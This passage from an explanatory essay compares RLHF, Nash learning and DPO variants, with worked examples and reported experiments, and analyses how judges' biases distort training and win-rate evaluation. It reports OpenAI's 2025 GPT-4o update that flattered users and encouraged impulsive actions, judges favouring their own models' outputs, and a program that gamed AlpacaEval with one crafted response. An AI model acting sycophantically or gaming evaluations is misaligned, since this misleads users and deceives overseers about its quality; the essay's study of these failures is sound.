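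A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose s = 4.6, and 96% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B both usually lose to C, but B beats it 4.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% for A. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A.

Now suppose the reference model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C. The KL limit prevents C from becoming common, so RLHF has to choose between A and B. With a limit of log 2, it moves almost entirely to B, yet 70% of people prefer A to B, and A's average usefulness is 0.21 compared with 0.04 for B. Nash learning would choose A because it uses the direct comparison between A and B.

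This failure occurs only when most comparisons in the dataset include a response that the policy can hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the reference model, as they usually do.

Even a better objective cannot remove all the loss. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority greatly values one response, everyone else slightly values all the others, and every pair of responses ties. With only one comparison per person, no method can identify the response the minority values. A developer would need different information, such as ratings of how strongly people feel.

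### Do better objectives produce better models?

Munos and colleagues tested their method, Nash-MD, on TL;DR summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of the current policy and the SFT model, with most of the weight on the current policy, and beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Training against the current policy alone gave a win rate of 48.9% over RLHF, and training against the fixed SFT model alone gave 14.8%.

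These figures don't isolate the effect of the objective. The Nash runs used a preference model and the RLHF run used a reward model, so one model may have been more accurate than the other. Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings thoroughly, and say they did not aim to show that either approach is superior.

One result suggests that optimisation also mattered. The policy trained to beat the SFT model did so 94.3% of the time, less often than any other trained policy, while RLHF did so 99.0% of the time. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison, all its responses score close to 1, which leaves little signal to learn from. The KL penalty could also explain the result, since a few more wins may not have been worth a larger penalty.

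Nash objectives bring their own optimisation problems. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, lists having to solve a two-sided problem as a drawback. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simple self-play and proposed a more stable method. A better objective could therefore narrow the objective gap but widen the optimisation gap.

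A more recent experiment produced larger gains but gives even less evidence about the Nash objective. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the policy generated responses, GPT-4o scored them alongside a response of its own, and the researchers paired responses whose scores clearly differed. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

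However, the method used DPO's training loss, with the current policy as the reference model. GPT-4o also gave each response a single score, so the labels for a prompt could not form a cycle even if GPT-4o's direct comparisons would have. Most of the method's special features concern the data. Removing GPT-4o's own responses, or the pairs kept from earlier rounds, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also ran ordinary online DPO, but the resulting model performed worse than the starting model, and they drew no conclusion from it. Every result comes from a single run.

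The evidence for repairing DPO is more direct when the policy cannot represent the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each training response. A penalty limits these corrections to changes in reward that would not alter the policy under RLHF.

In the paper's three-response example, perfect DPO training made the policy worse. AuxDPO can add a correction of 1.5 to each of the first two responses, which accounts for why they beat the third. The policy then only has to represent that the second response is better than the first by 1. With beta = 5, this gives an average reward of 2.03, just below the 2.04 of exact RLHF.

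The paper then reports results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's advantage may come from a better solution, but its corrections also change the course of training. When the policy struggles to fit a pair, the corrections can fit it instead, which weakens that pair's influence on the policy, much as dropping the hardest pairs does.

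### When people prefer the wrong thing

All the objectives so far assume that people's choices show what is good for them. Suppose two responses are equally useful, but judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and with beta = 0.1 the exact RLHF solution multiplies the odds of the longer response by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially gave the two equally often would then give the longer one 98% of the time. More labels would only make the estimate of the judges' bias more precise, and a better optimiser would bring the model closer to 98%.

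Random labelling errors do much less lasting damage. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model can rank nearly all new pairs correctly despite many wrong training labels, provided that fewer than half are wrong, there is enough data, and the preferred and rejected cases are clearly distinct. The errors cancel out because they have no consistent direction, unlike a shared taste for length or flattery.

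OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

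OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By this account, the fault lay mainly in what the training rewarded, and a stronger optimiser might have made the model even more flattering. But the account is the company's own early assessment and doesn't give results for each change separately. It also doesn't show how much of the flattery users preferred and how much came from errors in a learned reward. According to experts cited by Fortune (2025), small fixes might help, but a full solution would require larger changes to how developers build and train models.

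### Why win rate misses a bias the judge shares

A win rate treats whatever the judge prefers as quality. In the length example, a model that gives the longer response 98% of the time beats the original model in 55% of comparisons if the judge has the same 60% bias. Its responses are no more useful than the original model's, and testing more prompts would only make the 55% estimate more precise. In OpenAI's case, the company used users' reactions to help train the update and then to help justify its release.

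The same limit applies to Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, in which the judge that labelled the data also scored the trained models. Any bias in that judge counted as part of the goal, so the results cannot show how much a better judge would have helped.

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough to make the evaluation reliable. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who measured how much judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The average effect was about 24% when the judge had generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data only belonged to the same family. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o both supplied the training data and judged the results, so part of their gain could be due to this favouritism. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), whose program achieved a length-corrected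 win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 by giving the same specially designed response to every prompt.

Zhang and Ranganath's uniqueness proof is a strong reply. It implies that any measure other than a form of win rate must rest on an assumption from outside the preference data. Nash learning also fits their framework, so preference cycles are an argument against relying on one fixed competitor, not against win rates in general.

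Developers already make such assumptions. When they correct for length, for example, they assume that length should not count as quality. *RLHS* (2025) goes further by having people or AI judges rate a model's advice after seeing a simulated outcome of following it, so that they don't have to guess the outcome. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback, although the method depends on how realistic the simulated outcomes are.

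OpenAI also decided to look beyond users' immediate reactions. It added tests for flattery to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when comparisons between users of the old and new versions looked good.
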